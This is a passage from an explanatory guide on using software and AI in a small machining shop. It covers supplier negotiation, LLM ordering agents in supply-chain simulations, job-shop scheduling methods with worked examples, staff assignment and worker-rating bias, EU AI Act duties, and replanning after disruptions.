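The bracket shop faces the same risk with material certificates. If a certificate names the wrong alloy, the software will file the blanks under that alloy, and the cutting values will be wrong too. The shop should record who supplied each piece of information and whether anyone has verified it, and test a sample of the material from every new supplier. A language model that reads certificates can check that the document is complete and matches the order, but it can't check the metal itself.

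### Negotiating

A negotiation program needs limits from the buyer, such as the highest acceptable price, the longest delivery time and the payment terms. A language model can then exchange messages with the supplier while an ordinary program compares each offer with the limits. Walmart tried a negotiating chatbot from the company Pactum on suppliers in Canada. According to *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 article in the Harvard Business Review, the chatbot reached agreements with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so the chatbot mostly handled negotiations that nobody would otherwise have conducted. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well a chatbot would negotiate contracts for critical parts.

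A shop with 60 employees has less to gain, because it buys from a few suppliers and its orders are small. A large customer may well use such a chatbot to negotiate the price of the brackets with the shop. In that case, the shop should use its own cost calculation to set its lowest price before the negotiation starts.

Knowing what a concession is worth also helps in negotiations. At €2.40 per blank, the shop spends about €25,000 a year on blanks. A perfectly punctual supplier would let it reduce the safety stock from 354 to 132 blanks. If holding stock costs 20% of its value per year, that saves about €107, less than a price cut of half a percent. For a cheap material in constant use, the shop can therefore hold the stock and negotiate the price. For a special alloy needed for a single order, a firm delivery date may be worth more than a discount, because the shop has none in reserve and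 a late delivery delays the customer's order.

A person should confirm the final terms, at least until the company has decided how much an AI agent may spend on its own.

### Watching for disruption

A forecast extends the past, so it fails when something new happens. Ebrahim and colleagues included sudden jumps in their test data but placed them all before the date of the forecast, because no method can predict a jump that comes afterwards. Methods differ in how quickly they adapt to a jump. Suppose a customer who accounts for half of the blanks goes bankrupt and demand drops from 200 to 100 a week. Four weeks later, exponential smoothing with a smoothing factor of 0.2 still predicts a demand of 141 a week. A buyer who knows about the bankruptcy can correct the forecast on the first day if the software allows it.

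The shop can also track whether its forecasts are too high or too low. A sound forecast is too high about as often as it is too low, so five high forecasts in five weeks would happen by chance only about once in 32 times. After such a run, someone should stop automatic orders and look for the cause, and resume the orders only once they have found it.

Software can also predict late deliveries from material planning data, which according to *What if* (2024) was one of the earliest uses of machine learning in supply chains. But buyers can't tell from a prediction alone what to do about a delay. For example, a model may link express shipments to late deliveries because buyers often choose express for orders that are already behind schedule. A buyer who responded by avoiding express would make the delays worse. The paper therefore proposes adding causal methods, which estimate what would happen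 if the buyer acted differently.

Automated supplier ratings can create a new risk, because software that always recommends the supplier with the best score leads a shop to place all its orders with one company. If that supplier has a 5% chance of a long outage in a given year, a second supplier with the same risk reduces the chance of both failing in the same year to 0.25%, provided their outages are independent. They are not independent if both suppliers buy their aluminium from the same mill. Some researchers use language software to find such connections in online texts, but in a project that Brintrup and colleagues describe, the people who labelled the training data often disagreed on whether a sentence described a supply relationship. Asking both suppliers where their metal comes from is simpler. Giving the second supplier a fifth of the orders keeps it ready to step in.

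### Language models that place the orders

Even without a crisis, ordering rules can cause problems for suppliers all the way up the chain by amplifying changes in demand, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop aims to have five weeks' worth of blanks in stock or on order, which is 1,000 at a demand of 200 a week. If weekly demand rises to 220, the target rises to 1,100. The shop then orders 220 blanks to replace what it used and another 100 to reach the new target. A 10% rise in demand has increased its order by 60%, from 200 to 320, and the supplier's own orders may swing even more.

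Researchers study ordering decisions in supply chains with the Beer Game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order from the next company in the chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. In the best configuration, the models' costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams, but costs differed widely between runs. With GPT-5 mini, the average cost over 30 runs of the same game was 3,927, and the worst run cost 8,644. Orders varied most at the factory end, and they varied even when customers ordered the same quantity every week.

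Asking the model up to 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders more stable, so the cause was probably a poor ordering rule rather than random errors. Giving each agent a fixed budget did reduce the costs of GPT-5 mini by 25%. Further training on simulated supply chains reduced the average cost of another small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 1,585 to 952 and its worst result from 2,847 to 1,353. That training used information from all four companies. When each agent learned only from its own costs, which is closer to how independent firms operate, extreme orders remained.

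These were mostly models from 2025, but newer ones have the same problem. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models, including GPT-6 Luna, in a similar chain. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the far end of the chain. A textbook ordering rule also amplified the swings, though often less, while passing on each incoming order unchanged caused almost no amplification in normal operation. Two of the models ordered nothing in about half of their decisions and then bought large lots, although small orders carried no extra cost. The study used only three demand patterns, and repeating a game with identical settings changed one result by a factor of 17, so its exact figures are unreliable. It did not test the strongest models.

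Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, used larger models and added a storm that might close a port. The agents first received a warning with a 50% probability, then an update. A conventional rule did best when only the importer, the company directly behind the port, stocked up, and by only half of the expected shortage. Even then, it saved just 1% of the total cost.

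The warnings raised the average cost of all four language models:

| Ordering method | Cost without a storm closure or warning | Average change due to warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional rule, small buffer at the importer | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Most of the models ordered too much, even at companies that the port did not supply directly. With only 10 demand patterns, the increases for the two GPT models could be chance, but both Claude models did worse in all 10. All four ran with low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might improve the results. Still, the conventional rule was cheaper than every model even in normal weather, and it costs almost nothing to run.

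It is sensible to use a language model to read supplier messages and a formula to calculate orders. When a supplier writes that "the plates will slip a week because of the strike", the model can extract the new date and send it to a buyer with the original sentence. Once the buyer confirms the date, the material requirements calculation works out the effects of the delay.

If a company does let a model propose quantities, it should limit the size of each order and compare every proposal with the formula's result. It also needs a plan for when the model gives no answer. In Amar's first round, 22 of 288 calls to one model failed, and the test software treated each failure as a decision to order nothing. In a real shop, staff might not notice the missing order until stock ran out, so a failed call should trigger the formula's order and a message to the buyer.

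## Putting the jobs in order on the machines

The shop now has a routing, an NC program and 200 blanks for the brackets, but several other orders are also ready and need the same milling machine. In detailed planning, someone has to decide which job goes first. The sequence doesn't change the amount of work, but a bad sequence leaves one machine idle while parts wait at another.

### The job-shop problem

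A job is one order, such as the 200 brackets, and consists of operations, such as milling and finishing. Each operation needs a certain machine for a certain time. A schedule gives every operation a start time and must obey two constraints: an operation can start only after the job's previous operation has ended, and a machine can work on only one operation at a time. In a job shop, jobs take different paths through the machines, while in a flow shop they all take the same path. A flexible job shop is a job shop in which some operations can run on any of several machines.

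Researchers mostly judge a schedule by its makespan, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. A shop with a steady stream of orders usually cares more about lateness, which is a job's finish time minus its due date. A planner can minimise the total lateness of the late jobs, the maximum lateness of any one job or the number of late jobs, and each choice can lead to a different schedule.

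With several machines, the number of possible schedules grows even faster than with one. If each of ten machines can run ten jobs in any of 3.6 million sequences, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁵ combinations. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10⁴⁹ years. Many of the combinations are impossible. Suppose job A needs milling and then turning on a lathe, and job B needs turning and then milling. If the plan puts B first on the milling machine and A first on the lathe, neither machine can start, because each job must go through the other machine first.

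### Five jobs on two machines

Suppose five jobs are waiting, numbered in order of arrival, and each needs milling and then finishing. Job 3 is the bracket order.

| Job | Milling (hours) | Finishing (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 (brackets) | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

The jobs take 34 hours when run in order of arrival. Finishing is idle for the first 5 hours and again from hour 13 to hour 15, while the brackets are still on the milling machine.

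Johnson's rule, published in 1954, finds the order with the shortest makespan for two machines in a row. The planner looks for the shortest time in the table. If it is a milling time, the job goes in the earliest open place, and if it is a finishing time, in the latest. The planner then crosses out that job and repeats the step. Here the shortest time is job 2's 1 hour of milling, so job 2 goes first. Job 1 then goes last because of its 2 hours of finishing, job 4 second because of its 3 hours of milling, and job 5 fourth because of its 4 hours of finishing. Job 3, the brackets, takes the remaining place in the middle. The order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 takes 30 hours.

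No schedule can be shorter, because milling takes 28 hours in total and the job milled last still needs at least 2 hours of finishing.

Suppose the brackets need 12 hours of milling instead of 9. The better plan then takes 33 hours, so the planner loses three of the four hours he or she expected to save because one milling time was wrong. The sequence is still the best one, since the order of arrival would now take 37 hours. But the customer who was to get job 1 after 30 hours has to wait 33.

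Johnson's rule is guaranteed to find the best schedule only for two machines and some special cases with three. For larger job shops, no known method always finds the best schedule quickly, and planners have to choose among several kinds of software.

### Dispatching rules

A dispatching rule makes one decision at a time. When a machine becomes free, the program gives every waiting job a score and starts the job with the best one. The score may be the arrival time, the processing time, the due date or the number of operations still to come. For the five jobs, two simple rules compare with Johnson's rule as follows:

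| Rule | Order | Last job done (hour) | Average job done (hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 34 | 21.2 |
| Shortest milling time first | 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Johnson's rule | 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 | 30 | 20.2 |

A rule takes almost no computing time, keeps working when a machine breaks down, and is easy to explain to the person at the machine. But it considers only the jobs waiting now, so it may start a 10-hour job a minute before an urgent one arrives.

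### Exact solvers

A solver takes a description of the problem and searches for a schedule on its own. Constraint programming, the most successful kind of solver in job shops, needs only a short description. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses start times as variables, minimises the makespan, and applies the two constraints above.

For any two jobs on the same machine, the solver has to choose which goes first. It tries one order and works out the consequences. For example, if the brackets go before job 5, job 5 can't start milling before hour 9 or finish before hour 23. If the target can't then be met, the solver drops that choice and every schedule that contains it. The proof that 30 hours is the minimum similarly ruled out all shorter schedules without listing them.

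A modern solver that runs out of time returns the best schedule it has found and a lower bound, a makespan that no schedule can beat. According to *Mixed-Integer Programming vs. Constraint Programming for Shop Scheduling Problems*, classical constraint solvers could not give such bounds when stopped early. *JSPLib*, a benchmark library from ScheduleOpt, the maker of the solver OptalCP, lists a problem with 30 jobs and 20 machines whose best known makespan is 2,005 and whose lower bound is 1,926. A planner with that schedule would know that it could be shortened by at most 4%.

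The library contains 332 job-shop scheduling problems. Solvers proved a schedule optimal within a minute for 168 of them, including a famous 1963 problem with ten jobs and ten machines. They took up to an hour for another 44 and longer for 20. No schedule had yet been proved optimal for the remaining 100.

Mixed-integer programming, the other standard exact method, does worse on these problems, and ScheduleOpt dropped one such solver from its tests for that reason. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds a limit on the machines' combined power draw. On problems with ten jobs and 40 operations, a constraint solver found a schedule and proved it optimal in under 25 seconds, while two mixed-integer solvers ran out of time on several.

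### Improvement heuristics

An improvement heuristic starts with a complete schedule, changes it slightly and usually keeps the change if the result is better. Moving job 1 to the end of the order of arrival cuts the makespan from 34 hours to 31. Swapping jobs 3 and 4 then gives Johnson's order, with a makespan of 30 hours.

The search can get stuck at a schedule that no single change improves. Tabu search therefore forbids undoing recent moves for a while, and simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse schedule, but less often as the search goes on. These methods can handle very large problems and unusual constraints, and the planner can stop them at any time, but they give no lower bound.

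### Learning to dispatch

Reinforcement learning can replace the fixed score of a dispatching rule with a neural network. In *RESCHED* (2026), the network takes as input when machines and operations become available and how long each operation lasts. It scores every operation that could come next, and the program schedules the one with the highest score.

After each choice, the simulation estimates the shortest makespan still possible. If the choice raises this estimate from 16 hours to 20, the reward is −4. The rewards add up to the first estimate minus the final makespan, so a policy that collects the highest total reward also produces the shortest schedule. The researchers trained the network on random problems with ten jobs and ten machines, then used it unchanged on problems with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines.

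A trained policy is attractive because it makes each decision almost as quickly as a simple rule and can take more of the shop's situation into account, although training takes a long time. It gives no proof of how good its schedules are, and the reasons for its decisions are hard to interpret. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) addresses the second problem with a method that learns readable programs for choosing among known rules.

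### Language models that write rules, models and solvers

Language models are usually more useful for writing something that a person can check and run again, such as a scheduling rule, than for outputting a schedule directly, though some researchers train them to do that. In *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs* (2025), a language model proposed changes to known rules for reducing lateness on one machine, and a program tested them and kept the best. In one example, a changed rule produced the optimal sequence, while the original rule produced one that was only close to optimal. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) notes that rules written as formulas can be easier to interpret than a neural network.

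A language model can also translate a planner's description into a model for a solver. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tested this on six scheduling problems from factories and warehouses. With a single request, 14.8% of the scripts ran correctly as generated. When several agents divided the work and could look up the solver's documentation, the share rose to 59.3% overall and was 80.6% on the four easier problems. The language models mostly got the formulation right and failed when turning it into code.

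A missing constraint in a generated model is worse than a crash because it is harder to notice. The model still returns a neat schedule, but the shop can't carry it out. Before using the model, the planner should check that it accepts past schedules that worked and rejects clearly impossible ones.

The most ambitious approach is to have an agent write the whole solver. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a job-shop problem with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. In the best session, the agent spent 42 minutes on conventional methods with little success. It then fixed a target makespan, gave each operation a time window that met the target, and shifted operations until none overlapped on a machine. Whenever this worked, it lowered the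 target. The session took 102 minutes and cost about $10, and the resulting schedule's makespan was 0.9% above the lower bound.

Fifteen of the 16 sessions on this problem produced a valid schedule, but the longest of these schedules was 5% longer than the shortest. The program from the best session is more dependable than a new session, because the shop can run it again on similar problems and an expert can read it.

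### Results on standard benchmarks

The Taillard problems, published in 1993, are a common test for job-shop methods. *RESCHED* uses them to compare its learned policy with four dispatching rules and with CP-SAT, Google's free constraint solver, which ran for up to an hour per problem. The table shows how much longer each method's schedules were than the best known ones.

| Jobs × machines | Best of the four rules | Learned policy | CP-SAT, up to 1 hour |
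|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 45.0% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 20 × 20 | 42.8% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| 30 × 20 | 48.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 20 | 37.9% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 20.2% | 9.6% | 3.9% |

The policy is much better than the rules but much worse than the solver. ScheduleOpt lists all ten of the 15 × 15 problems as solved, with proof, in less than a minute, so a solver doesn't need an hour for them. On a 30-hour plan, a gap of 15.7% is almost 5 hours, which is a lot to give up to save a minute of computing.

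On very large problems, the agent-written programs did best. Albrecht and colleagues ran them against two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, on the same computer with the same time limits:

| Problems and measure | Time limit | Agent-written program | CP Optimizer | Hexaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten job shops with 100,000 operations, gap to the lower bound | 30 minutes, 1 core | 0.0–1.8% | 3.7–5.8% | 2.7–4.4% |
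| The same ten job shops | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 0.0–1.6% | 2.6–5.3% | 2.4–4.2% |
| 60 flexible job shops, average gap to the best known schedule | 2 minutes, 8 threads | 0.60% | 1.42% | 2.85% |

CP-SAT had an average gap of 6.42% on the flexible job shops. The commercial solvers ran with standard models and default settings, so an expert might have got better results from them. The benchmarks also have a regular structure that the agents exploited, and Albrecht and colleagues warn that industrial problems are often less regular. On 21 problems with transport robots, where the machines were the bottleneck, a published method based on CP Optimizer beat the agent's program on 20 and tied on one.

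The bracket shop's 60 open jobs might have a few hundred operations in total. At that size, a standard solver is a sensible first choice. CP-SAT is free, while a developer subscription for CP Optimizer starts at $320 per user per month.

Some published makespans are shorter than the proven minimum. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* lists seven earlier examples, including one of 374 where the minimum is 423. Albrecht and colleagues found the same problem with several results of a learned method for transport robots. Either those schedules broke a constraint or the researchers used different data. A separate program that checks every schedule against the constraints would expose such errors, and a factory can use one too.

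### Were learned methods compared with a good solver?

Learned scheduling policies were often not compared with a strong solver. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares its policy mainly with 14 dispatching rules, partly because it considers only rules and policies suitable when jobs arrive and machines fail unpredictably. But a planner can rerun a solver after each change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026) does this for its comparison, allowing up to 60 seconds for each new job. It uses a mixed-integer solver, though, and a constraint solver might have been a stronger baseline.

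Other comparisons restrict the solver or leave out training time. In *Learning Flexible Job Shop Scheduling under Limited Buffers and Material Kitting Constraints* (2026), CP-SAT had to use a sorting sequence that another method had fixed in advance. The policies in *Scheduling That Speaks* trained for 10,000 rounds on each problem, so a fair comparison of computing times would have to include training.

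Learned policies can find better schedules than solvers when problems are large and time is short. On flexible job shops with 40 jobs and 10 machines, the best of 100 schedules from the *RESCHED* policy was on average 7.6% shorter than CP-SAT's result after 30 minutes. A commercial solver might have matched *RESCHED*, since CP-SAT was the weakest solver on the flexible job shops of Albrecht and colleagues.

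*SLAB* (2026), which covers factories that make building modules, found that the better method depends on the size of the order. CP-SAT matched the learned policy within 5 seconds on every order of 10 modules, but the policy did better on orders of about 30 modules or more. A factory with a few minutes to spare can also combine the two by giving the policy's schedule to CP-SAT as a starting point.

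*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that in such combinations, a solver's guarantee covers only the decisions left open to it. If the model fixes job 1 in first place, the solver can prove that no order of the other four jobs gives a schedule shorter than 32 hours, even though a 30-hour schedule exists with a different job first. The same review found no comparison of complete systems that shows whether learning or optimisation is better in general.

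### Results from real factories

Field results are much rarer than benchmark results. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a pilot in a factory that makes parts for elevator doors. The existing rules kept one production line busy and left the other idle about a third of the time. With the learned scheduler, the lines were in use 98.2% and 100% of the time, and production took less time and energy.

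This was a single order of five workpieces. There are only 32 ways to divide five workpieces between two lines, so a simple program could have tried them all. The pilot shows that the old rules were poor, but not that the factory needed reinforcement learning to replace them.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) models a real coating process with breakdowns and changing setup times. Its policies matched or beat dispatching rules, but only in simulation, and they have not yet been compared with human planners. Liu and colleagues found several systems in operational use but no common basis for judging their long-term performance.

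Vendors are more confident. In Evertiq's *From Excel to AI* (2026), Mira Grünhaupt of the software company PAILOT calls AI-based optimisation a game changer that produces realistic plans in very short computing times. The interview includes no measured effects. A buyer can ask what share of a named customer's orders were late before and after it introduced the software, and whether that customer also cleaned up its routings or bought a machine in the same period.

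A shop can run its own test by switching between the old and the new method every week. If it finishes 12 jobs a week, it has only 48 jobs per method after eight weeks. Even if 25% of jobs were late with the old method and 15% with the new one, the difference could still easily be chance. About five months would give a reasonably clear answer.

### Constraints missing from the plan

The standard job-shop problem assumes unlimited space for parts waiting between machines. If the bracket shop has no such space, a milled job must stay on the milling machine until finishing is free. In Johnson's order, job 4 is milled by hour 4 but blocks the machine until hour 7. The schedule then takes 33 hours instead of the planned 30, the same total as if the brackets had needed 12 hours of milling.

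Such a constraint can also change which method is best. For orders of 50 modules in *SLAB*, the learned policy produced shorter schedules than CP-SAT when there was plenty of waiting space. Once the space fell below about three quarters of the peak use in an unrestricted schedule, CP-SAT produced shorter schedules because its model included the limit.

Setup times are another common omission. If every setup takes the same time, the planner can add it to the operation. But if changing from steel to aluminium takes an hour and changing between two aluminium jobs takes ten minutes, the total setup time depends on the sequence, and the software needs a table of changeover times. Grünhaupt also lists workers' skills, available material and limited equipment. Worker qualifications are part of staffing, but a schedule that ignores them may be impossible to carry out from the start.

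The quickest way to find missing constraints is to show a proposed schedule to the people who run the machines and ask which parts of it they could not carry out. One of them may know that two jobs scheduled at the same time need the same clamping fixture and the shop has only one.

### Objectives that starve small orders

Job 1 arrived first and needs only 7 hours of work, but under Johnson's rule it finishes last, after 30 hours. Any 30-hour schedule must mill job 1 last, because the last job can't leave the milling machine before hour 28 and only job 1 needs 2 hours or less of finishing. The order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 increases the makespan to 32 hours but finishes job 1 after 17, so the customer waiting for it gets it 13 hours earlier.

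Other objectives have similar side effects. If the software minimises the number of late jobs, a job that is already late can wait indefinitely, because delaying it further does not increase that number. If it weights lateness by the value of the order, it may put every new €20,000 order ahead of a €300 one. Always taking the shortest job first can leave a large order waiting for as long as small ones keep arriving.

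One remedy is to square the lateness. One order ten days late and ten orders one day late both add up to ten days, but the squares add up to 100 and 10 respectively, so the software avoids the long delay. Another is a hard limit, such as no order more than five days late. The shop should also check the oldest open orders every week, since the average can improve while a few customers wait for months.

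### Schedules that planners don't trust

According to Grünhaupt, planners resort to changing plans by hand when software needs a whole night to compute a plan or leaves out important details. Often they are right to do so, for example when they move a job because the only suitable fixture is in repair and the software doesn't have that information. The shop should record the reason for each change and, if the same reason keeps coming up, add it to the model as a constraint.

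Planners may also distrust a good schedule because it looks odd, such as one that puts the oldest job last. The software can help by showing the effects of a change. If the planner moves job 1 to third place, the screen should show that job 1 will finish 13 hours earlier and the whole set 2 hours later. The planner can then decide whether finishing job 1 earlier justifies the delay, as it might if the customer has already called twice.

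## Assigning staff, releasing the order and replanning

The brackets are now scheduled on the milling machine. Before the planner releases the order, someone has to make sure that the job can start and decide who will work on it. After the release, machines break down and deliveries arrive late, so the planner has to decide each time how much of the schedule to change.

### Checks before release

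A job that starts with something missing occupies a machine that could be working on another order. The brackets need material, tools, an approved program and a qualified machinist before the setup begins, and a good first part before the shop makes the other 199. Software can confirm part of each item:

| Item | What software can confirm | What someone has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The ERP system shows 200 blanks reserved for this order | Whether they are on the shelf, undamaged and correctly labelled |
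| Tools | Every cutter on the list has enough recorded life left | Whether the right cutter is in the right slot and its edge is intact |
| Program | The file on the machine is the approved version | Whether the clamps and zero point match the setup sheet |
| People | Someone with a valid qualification is on the roster | Whether that person has come to work |
| First part | All measured values are within tolerance | Whether the part came from this setup and has no burrs or scratches |

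Most of these confirmations only compare records, which can be wrong. If the supplier delivered the wrong alloy, the ERP system still shows 200 blanks. The program version is an exception because software can compare two files exactly, while a machinist could easily overlook one changed line.

A fixed checklist in the MES is enough for this, and it can block the order until every item has an entry. Each entry should be a scanned label or a measured value, since people can tick a box without checking the item.

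### Assigning people to jobs

Staff assignment is an optimisation problem. In its simplest form, every pair of worker and task gets a score, and the software looks for the assignment with the highest total. Suppose three workers have rated the tasks of one shift from 0 to 10:

| | Milling | Finishing | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | Not qualified |
| Cem | Not qualified | 6 | 5 |

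A planner who starts with the highest score gives Ana the milling. Ben then gets finishing and Cem gets inspection, for a total score of 16. Swapping Ana and Ben raises the total to 21. For larger teams, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

Qualifications and working hours are constraints, so no score can outweigh them. EU law generally requires 11 hours of rest a day, which means someone who worked until 22:00 can't start the next shift at 6:00.

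*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi et al., 2025) describes a planning and staffing system built for lines that make car parts such as doors and hoods. Some parts take much more physical effort than others, and workers had concerns about who was assigned to them. A constraint solver first decides which parts run on which line and when. A second program then assigns workers based on their experience, physical resilience, preferences and medical restrictions, and is designed to distribute unpopular tasks evenly.

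The researchers had tried to solve both problems together, but the solver often found no workable plan in a reasonable time. When the problems are solved separately, however, the first program may schedule two jobs at the same time when only one person on the shift can do them. The planner then has to move one of the jobs and run the staff assignment again.

In 16 test sessions, car industry experts rated both parts of the system as effective. They also wanted it to move workers around less and to avoid finishing orders too early. Ratings of proposed plans are weaker evidence than results from a few months of real shifts, in which people fall ill and swap days.

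For staff with medical restrictions, the software only has to store which machines they may not operate, so the diagnosis can stay with the company doctor.

### Systems that rate workers

The scores in the example came from the workers themselves. Other systems calculate scores from behaviour, such as speed, punctuality or movements recorded by a camera. Brintrup and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Both cases are illustrations without measurements, so they show how the errors arise but not how common they are.

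In the first, a manufacturer monitors workers' movements to certify that they carry out manual steps in the right order. The system is trained on recordings of men, whose body size and shape differ on average from women's. On the shop floor, it often flags women's correct work as incorrect.

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose the system wrongly flags 2% of men's correct tasks and 10% of women's, and that nine in ten workers are men. The overall rate is 2.8%, which looks acceptable, but a woman who correctly completes 50 tasks a day gets an average of five false alarms a day. The company should test the system on correct work by different groups of people and compare the rates. It could also check the product instead of monitoring workers' bodies, for example with a wrench that records the tightening torque.

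In the second case, a company trains a model to evaluate workers and removes gender from the data because it has few female operators. The data still include the shift, which can stand in for gender because women there tend to prefer day shifts due to caring responsibilities.

Suppose the day shift makes 90 parts an hour and the night shift 100, because the day shift gets the small batches, which need more setups. Men and women on the same shift work equally fast. If 15 of the 18 women and 5 of the 22 men work days, the women average about 92 parts an hour and the men about 98. A model that rates people by output will rate the women lower, although the difference comes from the batches.

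Comparing people only with others who make the same part on the same shift would remove this gap. Deleting the shift from the data might not, because a model can infer it from the machine number or the clock-in time. A useful test is to train a second model to predict gender from the remaining data. If it succeeds, the data still contain a stand-in for gender.

Workers may not notice such a bias. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. Half of the workers received their lists of items to collect from a machine and half from a person, although the same rule assigned the lists in both groups. Those who received their lists from the machine considered the assignments fairer and worked about 16% to 18% more efficiently. Since the rule was identical, their opinion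 can't have reflected a difference in how fair it was, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system treats people equally.

### What "high-risk" means in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and allows others under conditions. High-risk systems are allowed but carry extensive duties, because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A staff scheduler can be high-risk even though it cannot physically injure anyone.

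The entry on employment covers recruitment and decisions about working conditions, promotion and dismissal. It also covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers, or that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics. According to *Recital 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such systems are included because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

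The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a high-risk scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, declined shifts and managers' ratings, then assigns the best shifts to those at the top. It also describes a manufacturer's software that only compiles monthly attendance reports from hours the employees entered themselves, which is exempt because it does not evaluate anyone. The exemptions never apply to profiling, which the law firm Faegre Drinker describes as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as work performance, reliability or behaviour. The firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines also notes that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

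By this standard, a roster based only on certificates and available hours has a good chance of falling outside the entry. The system of Nasuta and colleagues would probably fall within it, since it assigns tasks partly by physical resilience. Using a solver instead of a neural network does not reliably exempt a system, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists search and optimisation among AI technologies.

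That regulation also postponed the start of the duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

From December 2027, vendors will have to manage risks, document the system and check the quality of its data. Employers will have to keep the system's logs, inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and appoint competent people to oversee it. These duties apply to a system in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A shop that buys a scheduler in 2027 should therefore ask the vendor who will meet them if a later update counts as such a change.

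Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. CDT (2025), a digital rights organisation, points out that the Act also prohibits inferring trade union membership from biometric data.

### Works councils and data protection

The later start date does not affect other laws. In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a say in shift times and in the introduction of technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An MES that records who milled which bracket and how long it took can qualify. It is best to involve the council before signing the contract, because the council can insist on changes such as storing times per machine instead of per person.

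The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis and a defined purpose for using personal data. If a shop records milling times to correct its routings, it can't simply reuse them to decide who gets a bonus. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it requires a written risk assessment before monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights.

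Checking for bias can require sensitive data. For example, to check whether its system disadvantages people with health problems, a company has to know who they are. Regulation 2026/1744 now allows employers to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, if strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

### Repairing or rebuilding the schedule

With the staff assigned, the five jobs from the previous phase can start in the order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, which should take 30 hours. Suppose the milling machine breaks down at hour 4, just before the brackets (job 3), and the repair takes 3 hours. The simplest response, called right-shifting, keeps the sequence and starts everything later, so the schedule takes 33 hours. No other sequence would be faster, because 24 hours of milling remain and the last job needs at least 2 hours of finishing.

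Suppose the machine is fine but the blanks for the brackets won't arrive until hour 14. Right-shifting would leave the milling machine idle for 10 hours and stretch the schedule to 40 hours. If the planner instead moves job 5 ahead of the brackets, the job fills the gap exactly and the schedule takes 32 hours, 8 fewer than with right-shifting.

Simulations show the same difference between ordinary variation and a real disruption. *BOLT* (2026) took schedules for simulated orders of 50 and 80 building modules and randomly changed every duration by up to 30% in either direction. With right-shifting, a learned policy's schedules became only 1.7% and 2.5% longer, and replanning brought no measurable improvement. But random changes partly cancel out, while delays add up when the times in the routings are consistently too short.

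*SLAB* tested six types of larger disruption, also on orders of 50 modules. After five of them, replanning the remaining work with its learned policy gave the shortest schedules on average, which were significantly shorter than those from right-shifting. After a short station breakdown, a constraint solver with 30 seconds of computing time did better than the policy. The solver did worse after an urgent new module, a material delay or a cancellation.

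The planner can also replace only the affected part of the schedule, a middle option between right-shifting and a full rebuild. After a machine breakdown, *CASCADE* (2026) replaces the shortest affected stretch of the schedule, looks for gaps on other machines and moves at most one operation already planned there. If an operation changes machines, the program also adds the necessary transport.

A sensible rule is to right-shift the schedule when jobs just take longer or shorter than planned, and to repair it locally when one job is stuck but others can go ahead. A full rebuild is worth considering when a bottleneck machine fails for days or a large order arrives or is cancelled.

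### Why constant changes cause trouble

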